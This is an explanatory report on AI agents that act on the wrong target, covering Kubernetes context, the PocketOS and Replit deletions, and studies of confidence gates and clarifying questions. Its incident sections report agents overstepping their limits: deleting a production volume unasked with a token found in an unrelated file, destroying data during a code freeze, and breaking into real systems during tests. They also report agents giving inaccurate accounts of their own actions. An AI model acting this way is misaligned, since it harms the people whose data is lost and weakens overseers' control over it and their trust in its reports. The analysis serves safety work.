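# Requiring AI agents to name the target of a consequential action before they act

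## What is the target of an action, and why is it often left unstated?

The target of an action is the particular thing it affects, such as a database, a file, a customer account, a patient, or the recipient of a message. An AI agent can choose the right kind of action but carry it out on the wrong target, for example by deleting the production database instead of the test copy or emailing the wrong Alex. People do this too, as when they flip the wrong switch in a row of identical ones. An obvious remedy is to make the agent name the target before it acts, but this helps little unless something checks the name against what the action will actually affect.

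### Agents and tool calls

There is no agreed definition of an AI agent. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), instead describes agents by their common features: some ability to plan, decide and act independently, over several steps, towards a goal that a user has set. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses a simpler working definition, an AI system with tools that let it take actions such as running code or sending messages. The simpler definition is enough for discussing targets, because an agent reaches every target through a tool.

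The language model inside an agent only produces output. To act, it writes a tool call, a structured request that consists of a tool's name and a set of arguments. Ordinary software reads the request, runs the operation and returns the result, and the model then writes another request or stops. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, which documents this loop for the company's Claude models, states, "The model never runs anything on its own." When developers build their own tool, they give the model a schema that describes the tool and the arguments it accepts. The model receives the schema and the results, but not the code that runs the operation.

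If a deletion tool has an argument for an object's name but none for the system that holds the object, the model has no field in which to specify the system. The software determines that part of the target from another source, and the model has no information about which system was used unless a result happens to include it.

### A delete command with half a target

Kubernetes is open-source software for running programs across a group of computers, which together form a cluster. Engineers control it by typing commands to a tool named kubectl, and agents can run the same commands. A namespace is a named compartment inside a cluster. Imagine a company with two clusters, one that serves customers (production) and one for trying things out (test), each with a namespace called `orders`. An agent has the job of clearing out the test copy, and it runs this:

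```
kubectl delete namespace orders
```

The command specifies the action and the namespace but not the cluster. The cluster comes from a context, which stores a cluster, a user whose credentials to use, and a namespace. Kubernetes' *Configure Access to Multiple Clusters* explains that once someone selects a context, kubectl commands go to its cluster with its user's credentials until someone selects another. Kubernetes' *Organizing Cluster Access Using kubeconfig Files* gives the exact rule that kubectl uses the context in the command's `--context` flag if there is one, and otherwise uses the current context from the configuration files. So if an engineer switched to production an hour ago to read a log and never switched back, the agent's command deletes the ordering system that customers use.

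Here is the same command with the cluster pinned down, on the assumption that the company's context for the test cluster has the name `test`:

```
kubectl delete namespace orders --context=test
```

The engineer's earlier selection now has no effect. (A `--cluster` flag would be a weaker fix, since it replaces the cluster and still takes the user from the stored context.)

Nothing else in the short command would have revealed the problem. Namespace names cannot identify a cluster, because every Kubernetes cluster starts with the same four, including `default` and `kube-system`. According to Kubernetes' *kubectl delete* reference page, the context flag is optional, and kubectl waits for a person to confirm only if the command includes `--interactive`. The stored selection can also be hard to trace. An environment variable may list several configuration files, and kubectl uses the current context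 from the first file that sets one, so the order of the files can determine which cluster loses its data.

Developers have already given agents tools that work this way. The connector in Anthropic's *Kubernetes MCP Server* (2026) uses the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of linking agents to tools. It offers the model a tool named `kubectl_delete` and automatically connects to the context currently selected in the user's kubectl, so the agent starts work on whichever cluster the user last selected.

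Implicit context is the general name for settings that fix the target without appearing in the command. Kubernetes is only a convenient example of it:

- In a cloud account, the command-line tool from AWS, Amazon's cloud service, takes its settings from a profile named `default` unless the user points it to another.
- In a file system, a path such as `build/old` leads to a different folder depending on the directory in which the command runs.
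- In an email program, "reply" sends the message to whoever the thread supplies, with no address in the instruction.

### Why people and tools leave it out

People leave the target unstated mostly because doing so is useful. Contexts let engineers switch quickly between clusters and then run commands without naming the cluster each time. Leaving out the target also lets the same instructions work in different places. Kubernetes' *Share a Cluster with Namespaces* gives the example of a program that calls another service by its short name. Kubernetes takes the short name to mean the service in the program's own namespace, so one configuration file works unchanged in development, staging and production. A full name would include the namespace, so the file would have to change for each environment.

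Users, by contrast, leave details out because they think they are obvious. "Email Alex about the launch" is a good instruction between two colleagues who know one Alex. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (Babu and Indukuri, 2026) points out that an agent has to work out who is meant from incomplete records, the conversation so far and the state of several systems. Developers want agents to fill in such gaps. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which explains the company's document on how its models should behave, says that a model acting as an agent should supply missing details by itself while keeping careful control of real-world side effects. An agent that asked about every gap would be close to useless. But the wording of an email and its recipient both count as "details", and a wrong guess about the recipient can do more harm.

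### How a target goes wrong

Babu and Indukuri separate two judgements that tests of agents tend to merge. Write $t(a)$ for the tool that an agent used in action $a$, and $t^*$ for the tool that the task called for. Write $\hat{e}(a)$ for the thing the agent acted on and $e^*$ for the thing the user meant. What they call an entity binding failure occurs when

$$t(a) = t^* \quad \text{and} \quad \hat{e}(a) \neq e^*.$$

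The formula describes a wrong-target action, which is the right kind of action taken on something other than what the user intended. It specifies the outcome but not the cause. There are at least three causes, and they need different remedies.

A reference is the words or identifier that the user or agent uses to pick out the target, such as "Alex" or "the old launch plan", and it may fit several things. Babu and Indukuri count a reference as ambiguous when more than one candidate remains plausible after the agent has considered the instruction and the available records. A better search sometimes resolves the ambiguity, but if there really are two old launch plans and nothing in the instruction or the records shows which one is meant, the only sound course is to ask.

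The implicit context may not be what the agent assumes, as in the cluster example. When `kubectl delete namespace orders` runs, it has exactly one meaning for the software, but the agent has a different one in mind. Human-factors researchers would call this a mode error, an action that suits one state of a system but is done while the system is in another. The user's identity can be hidden as well as the cluster. According to the Kubernetes project, it is "not always obvious" which username and groups a person ends up with after logging in to a cluster, and the project provides a separate command, `kubectl auth whoami`, to find out.

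The agent may also have the right identifier but a false belief about what it covers. Suppose the agent uses `--context=test` and the command goes to the test cluster, as intended. The agent thinks the `orders` namespace there holds some abandoned programs, but a colleague has been keeping the only copy of a month's measurements in it. Kubernetes attaches a warning to the deletion of a namespace: "This deletes everything under the namespace!" The agent's belief can also become false just after it is formed. kubectl does not check an object's version before deleting it, so if someone submits an update just as the deletion goes in, the update is lost along with the object.

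Naming the cluster corrects the mistaken assumption about context, but not the mistaken belief about what the namespace contained. In that second case every name was already correct, and only looking inside the namespace would have helped. Making the agent say what it is about to change is therefore not a complete solution.

### Stating, resolving, checking, confirming, recording

Proposals for safer agents often treat five separate steps as one, though each can happen without the others. In the table, the agent intends to clear the test cluster, but the stored context points to production.

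| Step | In the cluster example | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stating the target | The agent writes that it will delete `orders` on the test cluster. | The sentence may be false, and nothing ties it to the command. |
| Resolving the target | Software looks up the current context and finds the production cluster. | Nobody may compare the finding with what the agent wrote. |
| Checking one against the other | A program outside the model sees that the two differ and blocks the command. | In another case the two may agree on a target that the user never meant. |
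| Asking a person to confirm | An engineer sees a request for approval and accepts or refuses. | The request may omit the cluster, or the engineer may approve out of habit. |
| Recording the result | A log keeps the command, the cluster it reached and the person who ordered it. | The entry may come too late to prevent anything. |

A target check makes the middle step compulsory. It runs outside the model and blocks an action unless software has resolved the target and the result matches the agent's statement. Confirmation is easy to confuse with clarification, which establishes which target the user means. In Babu and Indukuri's design, clarification takes the form of a question such as whether the user means Alex Chen from the launch team or Alex Kumar from customer success. When asked only to confirm that the action should go ahead, a person can say yes while picturing the wrong Alex.

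The stated target is what the agent says it is about to affect. The resolved target is what software finds when it looks up that reference in the system's records. The executed target is what the action actually affected. All three should match, but any two can differ. Even `test` is only a label in a configuration file. It points to a cluster entry, which points to a server's address, and someone may have entered the wrong address. kubectl can also ignore an explicit name. If a delete command includes both `--namespace` and `--all-namespaces`, kubectl acts across all namespaces.

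The resolved target can differ from the executed one, mostly because the context can change between the check and the command. Software might look up the current context, find the test cluster and allow the short command. If an engineer switches the context to production in another window before the command runs, the deletion happens on production, even though every earlier step was correct. Adding `--context=test` to the command removes most of this risk because the command no longer depends on the current context.

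No system holds a record of what the user intended, so a target check can establish only that the agent's statement agrees with the system's records. The instruction may show whether the target is the right one, but sometimes only the person who gave it can say.

### Which actions are consequential

The steps above are for consequential actions, meaning actions that are hard to undo, visible to others or harmful if they land on the wrong target. An agent doesn't need to name a target before every file it reads. IMDA judges an agent's risk in a similar way, by whether it can change data or only read it, whether it can reach outside systems or sensitive data, and how easily someone could reverse what it does. An agent can move a meeting it put on the wrong day, but it cannot take back an email to people outside the company, and concluding a sale may create an obligation. IMDA's framework calls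 for human approval at significant checkpoints, such as before irreversible or high-stakes actions.

A simpler approach is to classify actions by their verb. Babu and Indukuri rate reading as low risk, drafting as medium, sending, sharing and updating as high, and deleting, cancelling and closing as critical. This is a sensible first sorting, and software can apply it without knowing anything about the target, but how much an action matters depends on its target. Deleting `orders` on the test cluster may take an engineer an afternoon to fix, while the same command run on production may stop the company from trading. Opening the wrong patient's record can also be serious, though the scheme rates reading as low risk. Because a command may leave out its target, a rule that applies only to actions known to be serious would require resolving the target first. The phrase "if they land on the wrong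 target" in the definition avoids this problem by basing seriousness on the worst thing the action could plausibly hit, given what the command leaves open.

Irreversible actions seem to be a small part of what agents do. Anthropic had Claude classify 998,481 tool calls from customers' use of its models and found that 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as emailing a customer. In 73% of calls, a human appeared to be involved in some way. The figures date from late 2025 and early 2026, nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, and some of the actions may have been simulated. Consequential actions, as defined above, include more than irreversible ones, so their share is probably higher. Still, if the true share is near one call in a hundred, a requirement limited to consequential actions could be fairly strict without slowing most work.

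Each of the five steps takes time, engineering work or a person's attention. The steps are divided among the model, the tool's developer, the organisation that deploys the agent and the person who approves the action. The question is which steps should be compulsory, for whom, and for which actions.

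## How have agents come to act on the wrong target?

On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted a production database at PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use to handle reservations, payments and customer records. It is one of the best-documented cases of an agent acting on the wrong target. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published an account the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, and Railway, the cloud provider that hosted the database, later published its own. The two accounts suggest that the agent, if required to name its target, would probably have named the wrong one in good faith.

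### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS used Cursor, a coding tool, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as the model. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes, when it ran into a credential mismatch. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, the unit of storage in which Railway keeps a database. For that it needed a token, a string of characters that gives software access to an account. It went looking and found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task. PocketOS had created this token, Crane writes, to add and remove web domains. The agent then sent Railway a single request, whose essential part was:

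```
volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...")
```

Railway deleted the production volume. Crane puts the time at nine seconds.

The identifier determined which volume Railway deleted. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* distinguishes a volume from a volume instance, which is the volume in one environment. The delete operation applies to the volume and permanently removes all its data. So the request had no field where the agent could have written "staging", just as the short kubectl command includes no cluster name.

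When Crane asked the agent for a reason, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion "would be scoped to staging only" and had not checked whether the environments shared the volume ID. Neither Crane nor Railway explains where the agent got the ID. One volume may have served both environments, or the volume may have belonged to production alone and the agent mistook it for the staging one. Either way, the ID was valid, and the agent's explanation suggests it was wrong about what the ID covered.

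If a rule had required the agent to name its target first, the agent would most likely have written that it was about to delete the staging volume. It would have believed this, but been wrong. A reviewer might well have approved the request, since the whole task was in staging. If the rule had required the exact identifier, the agent would have stated its target correctly, but few people could tell from `3d2c42fb` whether the volume was in production or staging. Software could have caught the error by using the ID to look up the volume's environments in Railway, finding production among them, and blocking the request because the agent had written "staging".

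A narrower token could also have stopped the deletion, without the agent having to name its target. In Railway's account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes that the token gave access to everything in the account, although Railway also offers tokens limited to one project or environment. A token for staging alone would presumably have failed against a production volume. Crane had complained that every Railway token was effectively all-powerful. Abdelwahab partly concedes this, acknowledging that the steps for creating a token did not make the right choice obvious.

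The two men also disagree about the damage. Crane wrote that Railway stored a volume's backups inside the volume, so deleting the volume deleted them too, and that his newest usable backup was three months old. That Saturday, people turned up to collect cars from firms that had no record of them. According to Abdelwahab, the request only made the backups look unavailable, and Railway later recovered all the data. He also says that Railway's dashboard already gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, while a request like the agent's took effect immediately. Railway has since given both the same delay.

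Written instructions did not prevent any of this. In its explanation, the agent quoted two of its own rules, one against guessing and one against running destructive commands in git (a program that tracks versions of code) unless the user asks for them. An instruction to state the target would have been one more written rule that the model might or might not follow.

### A live database in place of a throwaway one

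In late July 2026 a developer lost the contents of a live database because a coding agent gave it to a tool to use as scratch space. The fullest account, in Russian, is Antipov (2026), *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, whose title quotes the agent's own report, "The database is destroyed. I am to blame." The developer was reworking some pages of a personal website. He had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the site's database, hosted on Supabase, and let it run commands and repair the schema (the structure of the database's tables) by itself.

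The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, a command in the database tool Prisma that compares two versions of a database's schema. For some comparisons, Prisma needed a shadow database, a disposable one in which it replayed every earlier change to the schema. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026), an article for the company that makes Prisma, explains that the tool wipes the shadow database at the start of every run, without a prompt, because a shadow database should hold nothing of value. The agent had entered the live database's address instead of the shadow database's, so Prisma wiped the live database.

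Prisma reset all 22 tables. It then rebuilt the schema from an out-of-date set of changes, so two tables missing from that set no longer existed. The database lost its users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. *Incident 1676* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms from AI, dates the loss to 28 July and adds that the developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

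Unlike the PocketOS request, this command contained the full address of the database it destroyed. Antipov thinks the agent mistook production for a temporary environment. The agent may instead have identified the database correctly but failed to predict that Prisma would erase it. If required to name its target, it would have wrongly named a throwaway database in the first case. In the second, it would have correctly stated that it was using the live database to compare schemas, and the word "diff" would not have alarmed someone approving the command. A rule that sorts commands by their verb might also have allowed it as a read-only operation.

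A statement would have helped here only if it named both the target and the effect, such as "this command will erase the database at this address." A simpler safeguard, which needs no statement, is for software to compare the shadow database's address with the live one and stop if they match. Prisma's documentation told users to keep the two different, but Madden acknowledges that it could only warn them. Prisma 8, the version his article promotes, has no shadow database.

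### When the settings point somewhere else

Madden describes another loss in which the target came from implicit context. A developer asked an agent to change one field in a schema, and the agent ended up deleting 87 tables. The project's `.env` file, from which programs read addresses and passwords, pointed at production, and nothing in the tool checked this. The tool's warnings did not help much either, because its error messages included the flag that would override them. If the agent believed it was working on a development database, it could have sincerely named that as its target. Reading the address from `.env` before running the command would have revealed the mistake, provided that something recognised the address as production.

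Early in 2026, an outdated state file led both an AI agent and its user to act on the wrong target. Fortune (2026) reports that Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to update a website. He managed his cloud systems with Terraform, a program that lists the resources it manages in a state file. The command `terraform destroy` removes the resources on that list, so it can run without naming any of them. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, published under the name alexeyondata, Grigorev writes that Claude had unpacked an archive and replaced the current state file with an older one. He did not notice, and he let the destroy command run because he believed it would remove only newly created resources. It removed the whole production system, including a database with years of course data.

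A list of what the state file contained, including the production database, might have helped Grigorev. Naming the target in ordinary words would not have helped, because "the resources we just created" was what he thought he was allowing the agent to remove.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* mentions an incident, from the company's internal log of incidents with its own agents, in which the model attempted migrations (scripted changes to a schema) on a production database. The article attributes the attempt to overeagerness, Anthropic's term for initiative that the user did not intend, but does not specify which database the model meant to change. If the model mistook the database for a test copy, the mistake probably came from a setting, and looking up the connection would have revealed it. If the model knew the database was production, it would have named the target correctly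 and the attempt would still have been wrong.

Cybersecurity tests produced a similar mistake on a larger scale. According to Anthropic's September 2026 assessment, testers told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet, and they broke into real outside systems in four incidents. In one incident, the model recognised that a company was real but assumed it was a permitted target, partly because the company shared a name with the fictional company in the exercise.

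### When the words fit more than one thing

Two further examples that Anthropic adapted from its log begin with an instruction that did not specify the target. In the first, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". A branch in git is a separate line of work on the same code, and developers usually have local branches on their own computers and remote ones on a server they share with colleagues. The agent listed the remote branches, built a pattern to match them, and issued a delete command. Anthropic notes that the user may have meant only the local ones.

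A target check would have found nothing wrong, because the agent's statement and git's records would both have identified the branches as remote. But the user could have caught the error from a plain statement alone, such as "I will delete these branches from the shared server", if they had read it before the command ran.

In the other example, the user said "cancel my job", meaning a program submitted to run on a cluster. The agent searched the cluster, picked the job with the closest name, and tried to delete it. Anthropic points out that the job could have belonged to someone else. The word "my" limited the request to the user's own jobs, and a cluster normally records who submitted each job, so software could have blocked the deletion of a colleague's job without asking anyone. If the user had several jobs running, the agent would still have had to ask which one.

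An agent can also start with a clear target and lose it while writing the command. In November 2025, a user of Antigravity, Google's coding tool, was building a program to sort his photos. While trying to clear the project's cache, a folder of temporary files, Antigravity ran `rmdir /s /q d:\`, which deletes everything on the D: drive. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1433* records that the user's attempts at recovery largely failed. A news report in the database attributes the mistake to an error in parsing the folder's path, based on the AI's own review of the logs. None of the three usual causes fits this case well, because the words were clear, the settings were probably fine, and there was no misunderstanding about what the cache contained. A stated target would also have been most useful to an automated check in this case. The agent would have named a cache folder, and even a simple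 program could have detected that the command contained the root of a drive instead.

### Replit and the question of permission

In July 2025 an agent from Replit, which sells an AI coding tool, destroyed production data during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to make changes. The AI Incident Database lists *Report 6113* under an incident whose title describes the agent's commands as unauthorized. The agent's main fault was acting without permission, though people often mention the case alongside PocketOS. Reports do not establish whether the agent also mistook one database for another.

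If the agent knew it was acting on the production database, a target check would not have prevented the data loss. The agent would have named the database correctly, and a lookup would have confirmed the name. Enforcing a freeze requires a different mechanism, such as blocking changes to the database until a person lifts the freeze.

The PocketOS agent both acted on the wrong target and exceeded its authority. Its deletion reached beyond staging, but nobody had requested a deletion within staging either, and the agent used a token that PocketOS had created for another purpose. Anthropic separates these faults in its list of reasons why an agent might do something dangerous. It classes using a credential the agent happened to find as overeager behaviour, and taking a shared resource for a test one as an honest mistake. Yet Anthropic also attributes the deletion of remote branches to overeagerness,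 although the agent had misread an instruction about what to delete. When investigators give each incident only one label, they can easily fail to record that the target was wrong.

### What incident reports cannot show

Most of these accounts come from someone who lost data or from a company with a product to defend. Crane wrote a little over a day after the deletion, while customers were still in trouble, and he blamed Cursor and Railway. Abdelwahab used his reply to recommend Railway's other safeguards. Their facts may still be right, and the evidence is fairly solid where they agree, as on the text of the request. Their accounts of the token and the backups differ.

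An agent's explanation of its own action is weaker evidence. When Crane asked his question, the model wrote new text, which can give a plausible account of the action without describing what caused it. Futurism raised this objection to Crane's account, which relies heavily on the AI's diagnosis of itself. Fortune (2025) quotes the user in the Replit case as saying that his agent's report that it had deleted the database was wrong, and that he should have challenged it. Anthropic revised its reading of the cybersecurity tests for a similar reason, writing in September that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said.

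A full transcript would let readers check part of the PocketOS explanation by showing whether the agent looked up the volume or opened Railway's documentation. It would not show whether the model "guessed" in any sense that a person would recognise. The argument about naming the target doesn't depend on whether it guessed, because the argument concerns what the agent would have written before acting. An agent in the middle of a staging task would probably have written "the staging volume".

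Collecting more incidents helps less than one might hope. In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) gathered 7,246 public records of AI incidents for Cyera, a security company with a commercial interest in the problem. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to clean and sort the records, then reviewed the results by hand. They report 344 verified cases of damage by agents between September 2023 and May 2026, of which 188 involved no outside attacker.

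The figure of 188 is little help in estimating how often agents act on the wrong target. Cyera has no category for such actions, and its three main categories contain 59, 22 and 137 incidents, a total of 218 that matches neither headline figure. Some wrong-target actions are presumably among the 65 incidents of deletion and code destruction, but the collection also includes runaway bills and stranded robotaxis. Some details were also out of date. The article, published at the end of May, reports that PocketOS permanently lost recent data, which Railway's account contradicts.

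The collection also cannot show how often agents go wrong, because nobody knows how many actions the agents took without incident. Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a steep rise from December, which they connect with the spread of coding agents. The same rise would appear if agents had become somewhat more careful while companies used them far more. Halamish and Tokarev also acknowledge that reporting is uneven, since organisations may not disclose incidents or may never notice them. An email to the wrong person, for example, is easier to miss than a deleted production database. Measuring an error rate requires a test in which the right target is known in advance and every attempt is counted, whether or not it causes an incident.

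## How often do agents pick the wrong target, and does resolving it first help?

In a test published in June 2026, Babu and Indukuri gave agents tasks with easily confused targets. Agents that had to act chose the wrong target in about a quarter of runs, and showing them a list of candidates made no difference. Letting the agents stop when the right candidate was in doubt eliminated the errors, but they also stopped on many tasks they would have got right.

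### A threshold and a margin

Babu and Indukuri measure entity binding failures, in which an agent uses the right tool on the wrong target. A request with several references fails if the agent gets any one of them wrong. For example, "Send Alex the latest launch document" fails if the agent picks the wrong person or the wrong document.

Their remedy is a gate between the model's choice of tool and the tool's execution. Each tool has a list of things that the agent must settle first. For sending an email, the recipient is compulsory, while the thread and the attachments are optional. The gate collects the candidates for each reference from the available records and gives each candidate a score between 0 and 1 for how well it fits the request. Write $\hat{e}$ for the best candidate, $e_2$ for the runner-up and $s$ for the score. The action may go ahead only if

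$$s(\hat{e}) > \tau \quad \text{and} \quad s(\hat{e}) - s(e_2) > \delta.$$

The threshold $\tau$ keeps out weak matches, and the margin $\delta$ stops the agent when two candidates are nearly tied. Suppose a user asks an agent to email Alex about the launch, and the contacts include Alex Chen and Alex Kumar. With $\tau = 0.7$ and $\delta = 0.2$, and with scores invented for the example, the rule works like this:

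| Chen's score | Kumar's score | Best score above 0.7? | Lead above 0.2? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.35 | Yes | Yes (0.55) | Email Chen |
| 0.85 | 0.78 | Yes | No (0.07) | Ask |
| 0.50 | 0.10 | No | Yes (0.40) | Ask |
| 0.30 | 0.88 | Yes | Yes (0.58) | Email Kumar |

With scores of 0.85 and 0.78, both people fit well, and the agent should ask which one the user means. With scores of 0.50 and 0.10, Chen is far ahead but still a poor match, perhaps because the user meant a third Alex who is missing from the contacts. A rule that checked only the gap between the two scores would have allowed the agent to send that email.

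In the last row, suppose the user meant Chen, but Kumar gets a high score from writing about the launch all week. The agent is then confident in the wrong recipient, and the email goes to Kumar because the rule can only stop an agent that is unsure.

Someone also has to choose the values of $\delta$ and $\tau$. Lowering $\delta$ to 0.05 would let the agent send the second email to Chen without asking, while raising $\tau$ to 0.95 would make it ask in all four cases.

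### What happened in 1,800 runs

Babu and Indukuri wrote 60 office tasks involving email, calendars, documents, customer records and issue trackers. They ran each task on five models (two of Amazon's Nova models, Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B) with six methods, which makes 1,800 runs, or 300 per method.

Four of the methods required the agent to act. In direct execution, the agent received the request, the tools and the state of the simulated office, and produced a tool call. Two others first narrowed the tools, one to those related in meaning to the request and the other to those needed at that point in the task. The fourth gave the agent a list of retrieved candidates. The remaining two methods let the agent defer, by asking a question or declining to act. These were the confidence gate and a stricter version of it that also had to record evidence for each choice.

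| Method | Task done correctly | Wrong target | Deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct execution | 74.0% | 26.0% | 0.0% |
| Tools filtered by meaning | 75.0% | 24.0% | 1.0% |
| Tools filtered by need | 74.3% | 25.7% | 0.0% |
| Retrieved candidates | 74.0% | 26.0% | 0.0% |
| Confidence gate | 31.7% | 0.0% | 68.3% |
| Gate with recorded evidence | 26.0% | 0.0% | 74.0% |

No run used the wrong tool. A test that scored only the choice of tool would have given all six methods full marks.

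The result for retrieved candidates is only limited evidence against resolving targets first, because the list repeated information the agent already had. Even under direct execution, the agent could see the state of the office, including its people, documents and events. The experiment shows that a lookup does not help an agent choose between records it already has. It does not test an agent that lacks the relevant record, such as one that runs a kubectl command without knowing which cluster is current.

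### Two kinds of task caused most of the errors

Direct execution never chose the wrong target when the request was unambiguous, or when the difficulty was several versions of a document, similar customer accounts or near-duplicate records. It went wrong in 20% of runs when people or things shared a name, or when the same project appeared in several systems. It failed in every run on temporal tasks, where the right target depends on a date or on which instance of an event the user means, and on ambiguous tasks, where neither the request nor the records identify the target.

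The published percentages imply eight temporal tasks and five truly ambiguous ones. These 13 tasks produced 65 of the 78 wrong actions under direct execution. The 26.0% figure therefore depends heavily on the mix of tasks. Without the eight temporal tasks, it would have been about 15%.

Babu and Indukuri count any action on a truly ambiguous task as wrong, because the user never specified a target. The agent had to act under direct execution, so its wrong-action rate on these tasks could only be 100%, and 25 of the 78 wrong actions were wrong by definition. If there are two old launch plans and the agent deletes one, it may delete the one the user had in mind. Counting that guess as unsafe is reasonable, but the rate doesn't measure how often the agent picked a target the user didn't intend.

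The temporal tasks are more informative because each had a right answer that the agent could have found. The models typically called the correct rescheduling tool but moved an internal meeting about the launch instead of the launch event. All five models failed all eight tasks under direct execution. That may mean that models are poor at using dates and context to choose between events, but such uniform failure is also a reason to check the expected answers. Babu and Indukuri acknowledge that annotators may disagree about when a reference is clear enough to act on.

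### What the gate gave up

The confidence gate prevented all 78 wrong actions, but it stopped 205 of the 300 runs to do so. Comparing those runs with direct execution on the same tasks and models shows roughly what the stops achieved.

| What would have happened without the gate | Runs | Share of all 300 |
|---|---|---|
| The task was truly ambiguous, so any action would have been a guess | 25 | 8.3% |
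| There was a right target, but direct execution missed it | 53 | 17.7% |
| Direct execution found the right target | 127 | 42.3% |
| All deferred runs | 205 | 68.3% |

This split assumes the gate never completed a task that direct execution got wrong. If it did, there were more than 127 needless stops. Either way, the gate stopped at least 57% of the actions that would have been correct.

Babu and Indukuri nevertheless report that the gate's rate of over-clarification, or asking needlessly, was 0.0%, and they take this as a sign that the gate need not add friction to clear requests. But the measure counts only tasks that they labelled unambiguous, so it missed all the needless stops. For example, a user might ask for the latest version of a plan when the records show which version is the latest. If the agent asks which one the user means, the question counts as detected ambiguity rather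 than over-clarification, because Babu and Indukuri labelled tasks about document versions ambiguous.

Another of the paper's measures, "safe success", does account for this drawback. It gives credit for completing a task that has a right answer and for deferring on one that has none. Direct execution scored 74.0% on this measure, and the gate scored 40.0%.

The gate's value depends on how much harm a wrong action would do. The gate stopped 205 runs to prevent 78 wrong actions, or about 2.6 stops for each one. If the user spends a minute answering a question at each stop, the gate is worth using when a wrong action would do more harm than losing 2.6 minutes. That is clearly true of sending a confidential plan to the wrong person, but usually not of opening the wrong document. Real work presumably contains fewer traps than a test designed around them, though. If only one action in 100 would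 hit the wrong target, and the gate still stopped 57% of the correct ones, preventing each mistake would take nearly 58 stops.

A better gate might do much less damage. The formula calls for numerical scores, but Babu and Indukuri's experiment used prompts that told the model to compare the candidates and judge whether one was well enough supported. They did not train or calibrate a scoring model. (Scores are calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the candidates that score 0.8 turn out to be right.) With calibrated scores, a developer could vary $\tau$ and $\delta$ and measure the number of needless questions per prevented error. The experiment measured this tradeoff at only one point for each version of the gate.

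The comparison also changes two things at once, since the gated agents had both a rule for judging candidates and permission to stop. Babu and Indukuri accept that the other methods might have been safer with different prompts or with rules for asking. They also caution that their rates come from invented records and single actions, so the rates are not estimates of how often deployed agents choose the wrong target.

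### When agents are free to ask

Telling agents to ask about ambiguous requests does not always stop them from acting first. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks, with instructions to ask a short question when a request was ambiguous. On the ambiguous tasks, the models still changed something before asking in 38.8% of runs. One of these tasks was to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email when the thread contained two messages from her with that subject.

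The share of these runs in which the model acted without asking ranged from 20.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 62.2% for DeepSeek V3.2. It was 31.1% for Claude Opus 4.6, the model in the PocketOS deletion. As in Babu and Indukuri's test, a guess counts as a violation even if it is correct. Whether some tasks required a question is also open to dispute, since human reviewers agreed that one was necessary on only 10 of 13 ambiguous tasks.

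Models acted too soon in 10.6% of runs when the ambiguous items stood alone, but in 76.1% when the items belonged to an email thread, a recurring series of meetings or a family of linked tickets. The instruction to ask was the same in both cases, so the models may often have failed to notice the ambiguity.

Other tasks in the same test had one right target and a plausible alternative, such as an older email or a similar one from another sender. In these tasks, 7.8% of runs included a change the user had not authorised. That is well below the 26.0% in Babu and Indukuri's experiment, but the two figures measure different things, and the 7.8% covers unauthorised changes of any kind.

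In the same test, adding a confirmation policy to the prompt reduced unauthorised changes by 52–71% for three models on a subset of 115 tasks, but the share of tasks on which they achieved the user's goal fell by 13–17 percentage points. Babu and Indukuri's gate prevented every wrong action but reduced task success by 42.3 points. Only a rough comparison is possible because the tasks and measures differ, but it suggests that an agent can avoid many of the errors and still do most of its useful work. A less burdensome alternative, in which the model wrote out a structured preview of each change, significantly reduced violations for only one of the three models.

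Agents behave very differently depending on how clearly a request specifies the target. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 69 tasks, such as deleting a stale branch or restarting a service, adapted from documented incidents, security flaws and the behaviour of real tools. Each task had 32 versions that varied how clearly the request specified the action, how clearly it specified the target, and how much damage a mistake could do. No one approved the agents' commands, but the agents could stop and ask. A program compared the system before and after each run.

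When the request named a unique target in full, the agent affected something else in 9.6% of the runs in which it acted. With the vaguest references, such as "the old one", it did so in 75.1%. Vagueness about the action had a smaller effect, raising the same rate from 31.9% to 50.4%. Agents can often work out the intended action when they know the target, but they have much more trouble working out the target from the action.

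Ji and colleagues found that agents asked more often as the target became vaguer. They suggest that when the target is missing, the agent can see the candidates and easily ask which one is meant. Higher stakes made little difference. Agents acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would be contained and in 64.0% when it would spread through a shared or production system. An agent's caution is therefore a poor guide to which actions are consequential, which is a reason to set an outside rule for when it must stop.

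Whether an agent asks also depends on its harness, the software around the model that supplies its context and runs its tools. OpenAI's Codex-5.1-mini asked a question in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's own harness, but in only 10.5% in another harness, OpenCode. Ji and colleagues conjecture that OpenAI's harness gives the model an explicit tool for asking. The choice of model mattered even more. Within OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 38.3% of runs and DeepSeek-v4 in 1.7%. Asking more often is not necessarily better, though. *CLEAT* (2026), which presents a method for training agents to ask, reports that methods with similar rates of asking can differ substantially in how well the agent judges when a question is needed.

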